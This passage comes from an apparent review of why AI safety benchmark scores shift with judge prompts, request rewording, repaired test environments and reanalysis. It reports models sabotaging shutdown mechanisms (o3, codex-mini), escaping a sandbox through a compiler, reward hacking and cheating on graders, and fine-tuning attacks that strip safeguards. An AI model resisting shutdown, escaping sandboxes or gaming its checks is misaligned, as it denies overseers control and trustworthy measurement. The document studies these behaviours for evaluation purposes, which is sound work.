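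Researchers can also use small models to estimate the spread between runs. It is unclear whether that spread shrinks as models grow. Chang and colleagues stopped at 1 billion parameters because of the cost. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a 35-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy varied about as much as the small models' safety scores did.

A developer with only one run per method can still use a rough estimate of σ, the standard deviation of scores across repeated training runs. A gain must exceed about 2.8σ to support a claim about the method at the 95% level. If σ is 4 points, the threshold is about 11 points. For the three-point gain in the controlled comparison from OpenAI's safe-completions paper to meet this standard, σ would have to be below about 1.1 points. Large, heavily trained models may vary that little, but checking would require repeating at least the safety training.

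## How much a safety score moves when only the prompts or the judge change

The previous section's thresholds for a real gain assume that both models were tested the same way. If a developer rewrites the prompts or replaces the judge between releases, the score can move by more than 11 points without any further training. Several researchers have measured this effect by varying the test while keeping the model the same, so any movement beyond ordinary noise comes from the change in the evaluation.

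### Twelve wordings of one judge prompt

The April 2026 study *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* varied only the judge's instructions. Six models, including DeepSeek V3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave one answer to each of 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same answers under twelve prompts.

All twelve prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. They differed in whether the judge had to assess the answer claim by claim or give a single overall verdict, and in whether it was given the role of an experienced safety evaluator. Each of the four resulting designs had three wordings that were meant to be equivalent.

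The range mentioned earlier, from 13.3% to 37.5%, is for DeepSeek V3, a swing of 24.2 points on identical answers. Rewording alone accounts for most of that swing. In the design that combined claim-by-claim assessment with an expert role, the three wordings gave rates of 15.3%, 13.3% and 33.3%. A developer who scored an old release with the third wording and a new release with the second could report a 20-point gain even if both releases gave the same answers. Averaged over the six models, the full swing was 13.4 points, and the largest swing within any one design was 10.8 points.

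Copyright probably explains much of this. It accounts for 100 of the 400 requests, and the harmful rate on those moved by 39.6 points between judge prompts, while no other category moved by more than 5.4 points. People can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, so the wording of the judge prompt has more influence there. Scores on a test about chemical and biological weapons would probably be steadier, since that category moved by only 4.3 points.

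The models' rankings changed less between prompts than their harmful rates did. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other, averaged 0.89 between prompts. DeepSeek V3 ranked least safe under all twelve prompts. Models in the middle sometimes swapped places. For example, GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Sonnet 4.6 under one prompt (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower one under another (15.0% against 16.8%).

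The size of the gap between two models may change even when their ranking doesn't. GPT-4.1's rate of harmful answers moved by only 2.1 points across the twelve prompts, but DeepSeek V3's rate was 10 points higher than GPT-4.1's under one prompt and 32 points higher under another. If these had been an old and a new release, changing the prompt would have tripled the reported improvement, even though both models were scored with the same prompt each time. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which prompt is most accurate.

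Some tests are much less sensitive to the choice of judge. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests how well models recognise and respond to physical risks, re-scored the stored answers of five models with two other judge models, and no score moved by more than 1.5 points. Its judges compare each answer with a reference answer using detailed criteria, which probably leaves less room for interpretation. The paper kept the judge's prompt fixed, so its result doesn't contradict the finding about wording.

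### Rewording the request

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (August 2026) varied the requests instead in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They took 370 harmful requests from public collections and prepared four rewordings of each, meant to keep the original intent. They wrote these in advance so that all five models received identical text. The judge came from a company whose models were not being tested. A person labelled 185 of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed well with the judge on which were unsafe (Cohen's kappa of 0.86).

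Before attributing any verdict changes to rewording, the researchers measured how often the verdict changed when the request stayed the same. They sent the original wording to two of the models five times at temperature zero. Almost all of one model's repeated answers were worded differently, but none of the 370 requests went from a safe verdict to an unsafe one. The 95% interval for the rate of such changes is 0% to 1%.

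Rewording had a much larger effect. For those two models, 9.2% and 6.2% of requests received a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe answer in at least one of the four rewordings. Across all five models, the share ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%. The highest figure was for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which nobody measured the floor. Labels did change at temperature zero in Larsen's tests of smaller models, so the floor may not be zero for every model.

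Most of these changes cancel out when averaged over the five models, and the average unsafe rate stayed between about 8% and 13% for every wording. Zhou and colleagues compared a reworded set with the original 20 times. After they corrected for multiple testing, only six comparisons showed a significant difference, and five of those were decreases.

For an individual model, though, such a decrease can look like a large safety gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe rate was 14.9% on the original requests and 6.5% on one reworded set. The judge rated 94% of those rewordings as keeping the original intent, so softer requests probably explain little of the drop. DeepSeek V3's rate fell further, from 18.9% to 6.8%, but only 82% of the rewordings in that set kept the intent. Rewording can also change which model looks safer. GPT-4o-mini had a lower unsafe rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the original requests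 (7.6% against 14.9%) but a higher one on another reworded set (13.5% against 7.8%).

The same kinds of rewording also made models refuse harmless requests. Of 250 such requests, 6% to 18% were answered in the original wording but refused in at least one rewording. This suggests that rewording makes refusals less predictable in general, rather than simply weakening safety training.

### How often two models swap places

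*SafetyRepro* tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters under combinations of four prompt templates, three sampling settings, three numbers of worked examples (none, three or five) and two scoring rules. One rule scores the model's written answer, and the other compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers. Some combinations are impossible, which left 48 for four of the five benchmarks and 12 for the other.

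Two models *reverse* if one scores strictly higher under some combination and the other scores strictly higher under another. To measure how often this happens, the study counts the combinations that favour each model and divides the smaller count by the total. The result is zero if the models never reverse and 50% if the combinations split evenly. These are the results for the pair of models that reversed most often on each benchmark:

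| Benchmark | What it measures | Combinations against the majority |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Repeating misconceptions | 23 of 48 (48%) |
| BBQ | Social bias | 21 of 48 (44%) |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 17 of 48 (35%) |
| XSTest | Refusing harmless requests | 14 of 48 (29%) |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 3 of 12 (25%) |

On XSTest, the three models appeared in all six possible orders, so someone could have produced any ranking by choosing the settings. But these rates count every difference, however small. Two nearly equal models will often swap places by chance on about 300 items, so the table doesn't show that a large gap can reverse.

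Holding the scoring rule constant removes some of the reversals. On TruthfulQA, the order of the three models never changed across the 12 combinations that compared probabilities. Of the 36 combinations that scored written answers, up to 36% still gave a different order from the majority. Gringras likewise found large shifts between multiple-choice and open-ended formats.

The study also ran one model through three popular software packages, including Inspect, with nominally the same settings. The scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ, because the packages score different things under the same benchmark name.

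### Whether a judge follows the written definition of safety

A developer may also revise the policy that defines an unsafe answer. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether judges apply such a revision. Thirteen judge models classified requests as safe or unsafe under a standard definition and then under two altered ones. One altered definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. The other made every mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even in a neutral request for information.

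When given altered definitions of safety, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average on a set of 779 prompts in four languages, when more than 15% should have changed. Removing the definition hardly affected their accuracy under the standard policy, so they seem to rely largely on an idea of safety they acquired in training. When Alloula and colleagues kept the altered definitions but called the two classes "1" and "2", with no mention of safety, the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often, so they could have applied much more of the new policy than they did.

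A developer may announce a stricter policy and still measure almost the same thing as before. Replacing the judge while keeping the policy may change what counts as safe in practice without the developer noticing.

Judges' verdicts changed little when the definition changed but a lot when only its wording did, which seems odd. However, the two studies used different material, and most of the changes in the April study were on copyright, where a judge's training may leave its verdicts less settled.

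### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Using the same judge and prompt for both models cancels out the judge's errors only if it makes the same errors on both models' answers. For example, a judge that scores both models 5 points too high still gives the right difference between them. But safety training changes how a model writes its answers, so the judge may make different errors on answers written after training.

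Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the arithmetic. Written for unsafe answers, it is

measured unsafe rate = u × c + (1 − u) × f

Here u is the true unsafe rate, c is the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. If c and f are the same for both models, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (c − f). As long as c is larger than f, the judge understates the gain, but it can't show a gain where there is none or reverse a real one.

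However, c and f can depend on style. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 answers, half of them harmful, and had a model rewrite them as narratives. Human annotators gave the rewritten answers the same labels as the originals. HarmBench's judge caught 88% of the harmful originals but only 64% of the rewritten ones. The share of safe answers it wrongly flagged fell from 22% to 14%.

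Applying those error rates to three invented models shows how much the judge can mislead:

| Model | Truly unsafe (u) | Caught (c) | Wrongly flagged (f) | Measured unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 88% | 22% | 35.2% |
| New model, safer, same style | 10% | 88% | 22% | 28.6% |
| New model, no safer, narrative style | 20% | 64% | 14% | 24.0% |

Training that halves the true unsafe rate gives a reported gain of 6.6 points, while training that changes only the style and leaves that rate unchanged gives a reported gain of 11.2 points.

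Safety training affects how often a model apologises, adds warnings or offers partial help. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 judges which of two models gave the safer answers, then added an apology to the start of one model's answers and changed nothing else. Nine judges shifted their preference by more than 2 points, and five shifted by 10 points or more towards the apologetic model. One shifted by 8 points against it, so a judge's bias about apologies can also hide a real gain in safety.

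These judges are now old, and some were weaker than others. In the test by Eiras and colleagues, the judge LLaMA Guard 3 caught about as many harmful answers after the rewriting as before. But newer judges can also disagree about how two models compare. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) compared models with compressed copies of themselves, using prompts that asked them to continue an article built on a stereotype. For the most compressed copy of Gemma, the share of answers rejecting the stereotype fell by 27.6 points when Claude was the judge and by 9.8 points when Gemini judged the same answers. For a 1-bit model derived from Qwen, the two judges nearly agreed, at 28.4 and 28.9 points. Human labels might settle the disagreement over Gemma, but a person checked only a sample of answers from compressed copies of Qwen.

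### Re-scoring stored answers and labelling both arms

When the judge changes between releases, re-scoring the old model's saved answers with the new judge keeps the comparison fair. The difference between the two judges' scores on those answers also shows how much the change of judge moved the old model's score.

Converting old scores with a formula is less reliable. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had three open judge models and their successors score the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen judge was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, which a formula could correct on average. But 37% of the proposals in the top 30% also changed, and no formula based on the old scores could have predicted which ones. The newer Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its scores were almost useless. Zhang and Yang suggest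 testing a new judge on a fixed set of items with about 200 calls before relying on it. The developer would then adjust the scores if only the average moved, re-score everything if the order changed, and reject the judge if it no longer distinguished good items from bad.

A fixed set of human-labelled answers can also reveal when a company has updated a judge without announcing it. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the current judge re-score such a set at regular intervals. The answers and labels never change, so if the judge's agreement with the labels shifts by more than chance would explain, the judge must have changed. The method detected a real change of judge version in all 60 test runs. But it can't detect errors that depend on an answer's style, because the set contains only old answers, and the judge could score those consistently while scoring the new model's answers wrongly.

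*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) scored each answer with three equivalent judge prompts and adjudicated the disagreements. This makes the result less dependent on the wording of any one prompt, but it doesn't remove errors that all three share.

The developer needs human labels for answers from both models to find errors that differ between them. In the invented example, suppose the developer has labels only for the old model's answers and uses the error rates from those labels to correct the new model's score. The corrected unsafe rate would be (24 − 22) / (88 − 22), or about 3%, so the correction would turn a false gain of 11 points into one of 17. Using labels for the new model's answers gives (24 − 14) / (64 − 14), or 20%, which is correct.

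Fiedler found the same problem with real answers to biology questions, where an answer key gave the true scores. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used one shared set of labels put it 33 points behind. The best-performing method, which used separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, and even separate labels couldn't fully correct for that. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and weakening the claim when the judge is poor or its accuracy differs between the models.

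The safer the models are, the more answers people have to label to check the judge. Around 50 unsafe answers from each model would usually be enough to detect a fall in the judge's catch rate from 88% to 64%. To find that many, people would have to label about 250 randomly chosen answers per model if one in five is unsafe, or about 2,500 if one in fifty is. Labelling only the answers the judge flagged would take less work, but it would miss the unsafe answers the judge let through.

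## What happens to comparisons when a test environment is repaired

A test of an agent has more parts that can break than a test of written answers. A tool may crash, the instructions may conflict, or the agent may reach files the designers thought were out of bounds. Developers have good reason to fix such faults, but if they do so between testing an old model and testing a new one, the effect of the repair can look like a change in the model's behaviour.

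In an invented example, a test records how often an agent deletes logs to hide a mistake. The old model tries to delete them in 20% of trials, but the delete command fails 30% of the time, so the test records deletions in only 14%. The developer repairs the command and then tests a new model, which deletes the logs in 16% of trials. The published rate rises from 14% to 16%, even though the new model tries to delete the logs less often than the old one did.

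Repairs tend to fall between releases because stronger models expose faults that weaker ones did not. The effect on a comparison depends on what the developer repairs. Fixing a test environment changes the evaluation but not the model. Fixing a training environment changes what the next model learns, so it is a change in training even if the developer thinks of it as maintenance. Fixing the scoring code changes only the scores calculated from existing results.

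### Faults in the sandbox and the settings

One of Anthropic's outside testers ran Claude Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to keep an agent from reaching anything outside it. But the model could send code to a compiler outside the sandbox, and in one of thousands of trials it sent code that fetched outside files during compilation. The tester searched its earlier records and found that Claude Fable 5 had done the same on the same test. Without that search, the behaviour would have looked new in Fable 5.1.

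The tester fixed the flaw before running Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic says it has no evidence of what Opus 5 would have done in the same situation. Because the exploit no longer worked, a clean record for Opus 5 would not show whether the model would have used it.

Running Opus 5 in the old sandbox could fill the gap, but only with many trials. If a model uses the exploit once in 3,000 trials on average, there is a 37% chance that it won't use it at all in a run of 3,000. The tester would need about 9,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the exploit at least once.

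A wrong setting can distort a comparison as much as a broken sandbox can. Gray Swan had labelled some of its prompt-injection tests of the Claude 5 models "without thinking", meaning that the model answered without first reasoning at length, but a change in the defaults of Anthropic's interface had switched thinking on. Gray Swan corrected the setting for the Fable 5.1 system card. When Opus 5 operated a graphical desktop, 0.18% of attacks succeeded with thinking and 3.57% without it. If the mislabelled runs gave a result close to the first figure, a reader comparing the old "without thinking" score with the corrected one would see the attack success rate rise roughly twentyfold, even though the model had not changed.

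Anthropic found another such fault while testing Claude Mythos Preview on AI research tasks. Its test software limited every model's context (the text it can take in at once) to 200,000 tokens, even for models that can handle a million. Such a limit can make an older model look weaker than it is and so exaggerate its successor's progress. Anthropic re-ran Claude Opus 4.6 to see whether any scores would change, and it says the changes did not affect its earlier risk decisions. But it published only the updated scores, so readers of that system card can't see how much the bug had affected them.

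### Training environments that rewarded cheating

The login-screen problem in Mythos 5.1's training led Anthropic to audit every environment in which the model practised using a graphical desktop. Around half of them rewarded cheating or made it easy. Anthropic has removed these from future training runs until it can improve them, and added new environments meant to discourage cheating.

Repairing faulty environments complicates any later comparison of cheating rates during training. Suppose a model cheats in 2% of episodes in faulty environments and 0.2% in sound ones. If half the episodes come from each kind, the overall rate is 1.1%. A second model with the same tendencies, trained only in sound environments, would cheat in 0.2% of episodes. The developer could then report that cheating had fallen by more than four-fifths.

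The next model may also cheat less because it won't have been rewarded for guessing passwords. That would be a true training effect, but the overall cheating rate during training would combine it with the effect of removing easy opportunities to cheat. Testing both models on a common set of environments would separate the two effects, but the set would contain only environments in which the audit found no serious fault, so both models' cheating rates might be near zero.

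The removed environments would also make a poor test, because Mythos 5.1 had the chance to learn their loopholes during training and its successor will not have. A fairer test would use tasks that neither model trained on. Anthropic already has a baseline, because it built new computer-use tasks to check whether the cheating had spread, and Mythos 5.1 cheated in around 15% of them. The next model's cheating rate on the same tasks would be informative, provided that the tasks do not closely resemble the environments Anthropic added to discourage cheating.

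Some measures of cheating are especially sensitive to repairs. One of Anthropic's classifiers counts only cheating that earned a reward, so when a developer closes a loophole, the measured rate falls even if the model tries to cheat just as often. In a large family of coding environments, this classifier flagged between 0.12% and 0.44% of episodes for the models from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, and about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1. The rates at which recent models attempted to cheat in shared environments were much closer together. Mythos 5.1 may have given up more often, or its environments may have rewarded cheating less often. Anthropic cautions that some of the difference between models may come from the environments.

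### A correction to METR's curve-fitting

METR's mistake in estimating time horizons, mentioned earlier, was a fault in scoring code. Its formula for the chance that a model completes a task is

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The code that fitted this curve included a penalty on β², a standard technique called *regularisation*, but the penalty made every curve slightly too shallow.

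The effect depended on how strong the model was. Suppose a strong model completes 90% of one-hour tasks and a weak model completes 10% of them. With β at 1, the formula gives a horizon of 9 hours for the strong model and 6.7 minutes for the weak one. With β at 0.9, the same success rates give 11.5 hours and 5.2 minutes. The shallower curve raises the strong model's horizon and lowers the weak one's, so the ratio between them grows from 81 to 132. A model that completed half of the one-hour tasks would have a horizon of one hour at either value of β.

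METR removed the penalty in March 2026. Recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less, so the mistake had made progress between generations look somewhat faster than it was. METR did not need to rerun any models because it could refit the curves to stored results. It published the old and corrected estimates for every model side by side.

The same analysis shows that the effect of a repair on a score can be hard to predict. METR refitted the curve for Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. This strictly improved the model's record, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve was steeper without the failures on very easy tasks. If those failures had come from broken tasks, repairing the tasks would have made the model look less capable by METR's main measure.

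### The dispute over shutdown instructions

Instructions are also part of an agent's environment, and repairing them has changed a safety score more than any other repair described here. In July 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies the risk of losing control of AI, published *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025). In the experiment, each model worked through simple maths problems on a simulated computer, and partway through, a notice warned that the machine would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Three OpenAI models sometimes sabotaged it even when the prompt told them to allow themselves to be shut down, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed that instruction every time.

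Some readers objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model that accepted the shutdown couldn't finish its problems. Schlatter and colleagues answered with four clearer prompts, and the strongest gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Sabotage became less common, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when the prompt told it to allow shutdown even if it had not completed the task. Moving the instruction into the system prompt, which OpenAI trains its models to rank above the user's messages, made sabotage more frequent.

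Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reported a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 1,000 runs of each version. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model responded to the shutdown notice by immediately asking for the next task, which would trigger the shutdown.

| Version of the test | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
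| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes precedence over the task | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. (Zero cases in 500 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.)

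The two groups measured different things. Schlatter and colleagues counted successful sabotage, while the DeepMind researchers counted any delay as a failure, even if the model was only saving its results or looking at the shutdown script first. The DeepMind researchers also noticed that Gemini sometimes took no action because it treated inaction as the way to accept the shutdown. They clarified the instructions to say that it should keep asking for tasks, so part of the rise from 84% to 100% came from telling the model which action would count as compliance.

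Wording explains at least some of the disagreement about whether clear instructions end the resistance. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts. *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week project in a sprint run by the AI safety training organisation BlueDot, kept Palisade's environment and scoring and changed only the prompts, running o4-mini 100 times with each set. The model prevented shutdown in about 15% of runs with Palisade's prompts and in none with prompts modelled on DeepMind's. The test is small and covers one model, but a change in environment or scoring cannot explain the drop.

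A commenter on the Palisade post got almost the same result with different wording. The commenter's prompt described the problems as a graded exercise in which the model would earn points for letting the shutdown happen, and it clarified confusing details, such as the use of "task" for both a single problem and the whole set. The commenter found no sabotage by o3 or o4-mini in 100 runs each, and one case in 100 runs by codex-mini. The o3 result is the cleanest because the commenter had adjusted the prompt while testing it on the other two models.

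The groups also raised the stakes. When Schlatter and colleagues warned models that they would never run again, sabotage rose substantially in every model tested. When DeepMind gave clear instructions, threatening to wipe and replace the model made no difference. The threats and the tests differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that the stakes may matter mainly when a model is unsure which instruction takes priority.

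DeepMind's researchers concluded that this environment provides little evidence of a drive for self-preservation, though they allowed that the models might have a mild preference for it. They also expect that resistance could return if the test were suitably modified. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a 2026 philosophy paper, accepts the experiments as evidence that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations. It adds that most of Palisade's results for twelve other models might count against the idea that such resistance is widespread.

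A developer who tested o3 with the original prompt and its successor with a clarified one could report that sabotage had fallen from 79% to zero, even though o3 would also have scored zero with the clarified prompt. The original prompt is still useful as a test, because real users often write instructions that leave it unclear which goal comes first. The developer should therefore keep both versions and test both models on each.

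### Re-running models and excluding faulty trials

After a test environment is repaired, the safest course is to re-run every model in the comparison and publish the scores from before and after the repair. Readers can then see how the repair changed the old model's scores and judge whether the old environment was broken or merely different. If the old model is no longer available and the fault affected only some tasks, the developer can drop those tasks from both models' results and compare the models on the rest.

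Sometimes a fault spoils individual trials, and the developer excludes them. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on AI research tasks, its software checked every transcript for tool faults, environment faults, refusals and cheating. The software found two kinds of cheating that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. On a task that rewarded faster training code, the model moved the computation outside the timed section. On a forecasting task, the model found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded all flagged trials from the final scores, and people checked every trial with a top score.

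The rule makes sense for measuring ability, since a score obtained by cheating shows little about forecasting skill. Using it in a safety test could be a serious mistake, because cheating and refusing may be the behaviours the test is meant to count.

The way a team looks for faulty trials can also create an apparent improvement. Suppose a model behaves unsafely in 40 of 400 trials, and a fifth of all trials have a fault unrelated to the model's behavior. If the team inspects every trial, it removes 80, of which about 8 are unsafe, and the unsafe rate stays at 10%. If it inspects only the unsafe trials, perhaps because they look suspicious, it removes only those 8, and the rate drops to 8.2%. Whoever decides which trials are valid should inspect all of them, or a random sample from each model, without knowing which model produced them.

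Excluding faulty trials by the same rule for both models can still mislead if one model causes more of the faults. Suppose two models each try something unsafe in 40 of 200 trials, but the new one uses more forceful commands and crashes the sandbox in half of those cases. Excluding crashed trials leaves the new model with 20 unsafe trials out of 180, or 11%, compared with 20% for the old model. Faults unrelated to the model's behaviour, such as Gringras's runs of the wrong version of Gemini, don't create this problem.

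A developer can check how much the exclusions matter by counting all the excluded trials as safe, then counting them all as unsafe. In the crash example, this puts the new model's unsafe rate between 10% and 20%, so the apparent 9-point improvement could actually be anywhere from 0 to 10 points. To narrow that range, someone has to read the transcripts of the crashed trials to see what the model was doing when the sandbox failed.

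## Whether published safety gains survive reanalysis

A safety score can change for reasons other than training, but it is harder to tell how often those reasons explain published gains. The main evidence comes from *reanalysis*, which means re-scoring, re-running or re-testing a published result to see whether its conclusion holds. Several prominent reanalyses have undermined the original claims, but they don't establish that safety results usually fail when checked.

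A published safety gain can fail reanalysis in three ways. Another team may run the same test and get a different number. It may get the same number but find that the gain disappears after a small change to the set-up. Or the gain may be stable, but something other than the claimed cause produced it. Cause was also the issue in the dispute over o3, where nobody doubted that the model sabotaged its shutdown, but people disagreed about whether it did so out of self-preservation or because its instructions were unclear.

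### Two safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and train the model further. A little fine-tuning is often enough to undo its safety training, so several groups have tried to build more durable safeguards. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested two of them in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

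The first defence was RepNoise, from *Representation Noising* (2024). It trains a model until its internal representations of harmful questions and answers resemble random noise, which is meant to remove the information an attacker would want. *Representation Noising* reported that a protected version of Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledged that a high learning rate could break the defence.

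The second was TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR simulates attackers who fine-tune the model, and adjusts the model so that their attacks fail. Tamirisa and colleagues used it mainly to remove knowledge relevant to weapons, and tested it on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, where guessing scores 25%. A good safeguard keeps the model near 25% even after an attack. They tried 28 attacks and reported resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

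Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise using the released model and the original code, data and settings. Their only change was to shuffle the fine-tuning data, which the original code always presented in the same order, and run each attack five times with different random seeds. Without shuffling, they reproduced the published result. With shuffling, the published result lay within the range of the five runs, but at two of the three learning rates the worst run left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

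The results for TAR were similar. The original paper reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biosecurity score to about 45%. Those figures also fell within the range of five new runs, but the most successful run of each attack raised the score above 60%, close to the model's score before the safeguard was added.

Qi and colleagues then varied other ordinary details of the evaluation:

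| What changed | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning software | About as harmful as no protection, and more consistently | Attacks steadier and generally more successful |
| Fine-tuning settings | Not varied separately | An unreliable attack became a consistent one |
| Prompt format and way of reading answers | Not varied | First released version scored above 45% with no attack at all |
| Harmless fine-tuning data | 100 examples largely restored harmful answers | Score largely recovered |

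The last row shows that the safeguards had not worked as described. Harmless examples can't teach a model the dangerous material it has supposedly lost, so much of that material must still have been there. TAR did make some attacks harder. Qi and colleagues traced this to the first few steps of fine-tuning, when the model's errors jumped, and they suspect that the resulting large updates damaged the model. Attacks that started with smaller updates avoided the problem.

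Changing the prompt format no longer exposed the knowledge in a second version of TAR, but that version had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. The original tests had not detected this side effect.

Whether TAR failed depends partly on whether one judges it by the average attack or the worst one. Qi and colleagues use the worst, because an attacker can try again. If an attack works on one run in five, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success. The original paper averaged over its 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. LoRA, a popular, low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, largely broke TAR in both teams' tests. But it made up only two of the 28 attacks, so it had little influence on the average.

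Most safety ablations are used to support claims about averages. If a paper reports that new training data lowered the average unsafe rate, one bad run out of five does not refute that claim, though the spread between runs may still be too wide to support it.

### How the original authors responded

The reanalysis was cooperative. Qi and colleagues checked with both teams that they had implemented the methods correctly, and tested the second version of TAR at its developers' request. Qi and Wei had earlier given the RepNoise team feedback, which the team's paper acknowledges. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qi and colleagues' criticism among RepNoise's limitations.

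The final version of the TAR paper, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), is in effect the team's published reply, and it appeared at the same conference as the reanalysis. In its abstract, the team claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning, down from "thousands" in the 2024 version. The team also uses 26 attacks instead of 28 and averages the results over repeated seeds. Whatever prompted these changes, the narrower claim fits the reanalysis better.

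A substantial safety gain remains. After the attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2% on the biosecurity questions, compared with 61% to 66% for four other safeguards and 70.5% for a model with no safeguard. This is an average, so it doesn't resolve the objection about the worst case. Before any attack, TAR also lowered the model's score on general knowledge outside the restricted subject from 67.3% to 54.7%.

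The evaluation also changed between the two versions of the paper. One rival safeguard has the same scores before the attacks in both versions, so the model was probably the same, but its average score after the attacks rose from 57.2% in 2024 to 66.0% in 2025. Comparing TAR's score from the new version with the rival's from the old one would understate the gap between them by almost nine points.

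### Incoherent answers that count as unsafe

A safety score can also mislead when the model has stopped making sense. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the study by Fraser and colleagues, fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets. They tested each model on 1,840 unsafe requests and, for four of the datasets, also measured how well it had learned its task. They argue that researchers should choose training settings by how well the model does its task, as a practitioner would, because safety methods can't be compared fairly if the settings are arbitrary.

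One dataset, ARC, consists of school science questions with one-letter answers. After training on it, the Qwen models often answered unsafe requests with a single letter too. The judge, Llama Guard 3, marked many of these answers as unsafe, although a reply of "C" to a request for dangerous instructions contains no instructions. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the measured rate of harmful answers was 6.8% before fine-tuning and 35.8% after training on ARC, but only 7.0% after training on maths problems.

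This error can create a false safety gain as well as a false loss. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts the weights after fine-tuning to preserve the effect of earlier safety training. On the smaller Qwen model trained on ARC, SafeLoRA cut the harmful rate from 48.7% to less than 6%. It also reduced incoherence after this kind of training, so part of that drop probably came from the judge receiving readable answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting a measure of coherence next to the safety score to catch this problem.

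Even when the answers were coherent, the choice of test or judge affected whether a model looked safer. After training on maths problems, the larger Llama model looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful prompts. As the smallest Llama model was trained on general instructions, one judge flagged fewer harmful answers, while another flagged more compliance with unsafe requests.

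SafeLoRA's benefit partly held up across 16 pairings of a model with a dataset. With the most accurate version of the model from each method, SafeLoRA had a lower harmful rate than ordinary fine-tuning in 11 pairings and a higher one, by at most about 4 points, in the other five. With SafeLoRA's safest version instead, its harmful rate was lower in 15 pairings, but this comparison is biased toward SafeLoRA because only its version was chosen for safety.

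The safest versions could also be much worse at their tasks. The larger Llama model solved 68.5% of the maths problems after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 49.7% in its safest SafeLoRA version. However, its most accurate SafeLoRA version solved 67.8%, with less than half the harmful rate of ordinary fine-tuning.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A gain can be stable and coherent even if safety training contributed little to it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how far safety test scores reflect general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on a dozen ability tests. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means more capable models always score as safer, and −100% means they always score as less safe.

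| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 82% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding misconceptions) | 81% |
| CrowS-Pairs (social bias) | 29% |
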